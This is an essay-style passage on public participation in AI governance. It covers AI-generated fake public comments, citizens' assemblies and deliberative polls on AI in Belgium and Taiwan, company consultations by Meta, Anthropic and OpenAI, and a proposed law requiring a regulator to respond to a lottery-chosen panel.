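Fake public comments predate AI chatbots. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal net neutrality rules were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them using automated software. Many of the fake comments were easy to spot in bulk because they repeated the same phrases.

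Language models can write many public comments that differ from one another and pass as human. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up over half of all the comments received. When Weiss asked people to distinguish them from human comments, they did no better than chance. He then told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

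Nobody has a reliable count of AI-written comments today. Detection software makes mistakes, and a person may use a chatbot to express a sincere opinion. The screening that Tran and colleagues used would also miss many AI-written comments, because a current model can easily write thousands of three-page comments with different wording and plenty of citations, some possibly invented.

Mass-produced comments matter less if agencies treat comments as evidence instead of counting them as votes. A thousand comments making one good point are then worth about as much as one. But officials still have to find that point, and a flood of plausible text makes this harder. On the other hand, chatbots could help people who can't afford a lawyer write the kind of comment that agencies take seriously.

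### How a panel chosen by lot works

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually choose its members through two lotteries. In the first, they might send letters to 20,000 random addresses and get 600 volunteers. The second picks 100 of those volunteers so that the panel matches the population on age, sex, education and region. Members are normally paid. They hear from and question experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations.

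The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Participants answer the same questions before and after the discussions, and they don't draft anything at the end. Researchers can then measure how opinions changed, ideally in comparison with a similar group that did not take part.

Belgium held a citizens' assembly on AI in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU governments. Sixty residents met over three weekends and wrote a statement of what they wanted from AI, meant to inform the EU's priorities for the next five years. The assembly could hardly have influenced the AI Act, the EU's most important decision about AI, because negotiators had agreed its text the previous December. No EU institution had to respond to the statement either.

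Fake advertisements using celebrities' faces were a serious problem in Taiwan when its digital ministry organised an online deliberative poll on AI and false information in March 2024. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers. Participants strongly favoured making platforms verify who pays for advertisements and holding them liable for fraud. In July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law containing similar duties. The government already wanted to act against these scams, so the poll may have made the law easier to pass rather than caused it.

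### What companies did with public input

AI companies have run consultations too, on narrower subjects. Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a deliberative poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and published the results in 2024. After the discussions, participants were generally more positive about AI, and most accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. Stanford held a similar forum in 2025 with several companies, including Meta and Cohere. About 500 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents and were much more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than handling medical or financial matters.

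Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on the public's answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's list, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later used a principle from this work, about respecting people with disabilities, in Claude 3, but did not adopt the whole list.

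In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people in several countries rank possible answers to difficult prompts, and compared their choices with its own rules for how models should behave. It changed some rules and kept others that participants disagreed with. Participants answered a survey, so they could not question experts or persuade one another.

Each of these exercises was about how a chatbot should behave, and the company kept the final decision. None let the public decide whether to train a larger model or delay a release. They are closer to market research than to democratic control, though the results may well improve the products.

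### Objections to citizens' panels

The most common objection is that panels are too small. Suppose 55% of the public would support a safety rule after hearing the evidence. A random panel of 60 would have about a 74% chance of producing a majority for it, and a panel of 450 would have about a 98% chance. If 70% of the public would support the rule, even the smaller panel would almost certainly produce a majority. Small panels are therefore unreliable mainly on close questions, where organisers could require a two-thirds majority or hold a second panel.

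Making an assembly larger does not correct for bias in who agrees to take part. People willing to spend three weekends discussing AI may be more interested in it, or more worried about it, than people who ignore the invitation letter. Paying participants and providing childcare help reduce this bias, and organisers can include attitudes to AI among the characteristics they match in the second lottery.

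Organisers can also influence a panel through their choice of questions and witnesses. A company that asks only how its chatbot should talk is unlikely to learn whether the panel thinks the chatbot should have been released. To limit this influence, opposing groups can each choose some of the witnesses, and panel members can ask for more. A better check would be to run two panels with different organisers. If both reached the same conclusion, the organisers' framing would be an unlikely explanation.

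In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that members of a citizens' assembly no longer think like everyone else once they have studied a subject, so asking the public to accept their verdict is asking for blind deference. This objection seems right if the assembly has the last word, but it is weaker if the assembly gives its reasons to elected officials or voters who can reject them. Ireland's assembly recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, and voters made the final choice in a referendum the next year, when 66% voted to end the constitutional ban.

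Most panels have the opposite problem, since politicians can ignore them. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. British Columbia's government made a firmer promise in 2004, to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its assembly recommended. The proposal won almost 58% of the vote, short of the 60% it needed.

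### A duty to answer

A law could give a panel influence without giving it the final decision. The German-speaking part of Belgium has done this since 2019. Its parliament must debate the recommendations of citizens' assemblies in public and explain any that it rejects. A similar law for an AI regulator might work like this:

1. Every two years, an independent body chooses 150 people by lot. Neither the regulator nor the companies have any part in selecting them.
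2. The panel considers the values behind the regulator's tests, such as how to weigh closed hospitals against earlier access to a useful model. It does not rule on individual releases, which would come too quickly for it.
3. Developers, their critics and the regulator each choose some of the witnesses. The organisers publish the evidence, the votes and any minority report, withholding only details that would help an attacker.
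4. Within 90 days, the regulator must accept each recommendation or reject it with written reasons that address the panel's main argument.
5. If the regulator rejects a recommendation that two-thirds of the panel supported, its head must defend the decision at a public hearing of the legislature.
6. A court can order the regulator to respond if it misses the deadline or ignores the argument, but cannot decide the policy itself.

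In the invented hospital software case, the staff valued the harm of an attack at 100 and voters valued it at 300. This panel could hear from hospital managers and patients before recommending a figure. The regulator might still choose 100, but it would have to explain why, months before any company applied to release a model.

The assembly's 150 members spend far longer on the subject than a voter can, as the Cambridge citizens' board did with genetic engineering. They also have no campaigns to finance. Companies could still try to lobby them, so the organisers should keep the members' names private until the assembly finishes. In the United States, the president could still order the regulator to reject every recommendation, but the regulator would then have to defend that choice in writing and before Congress.
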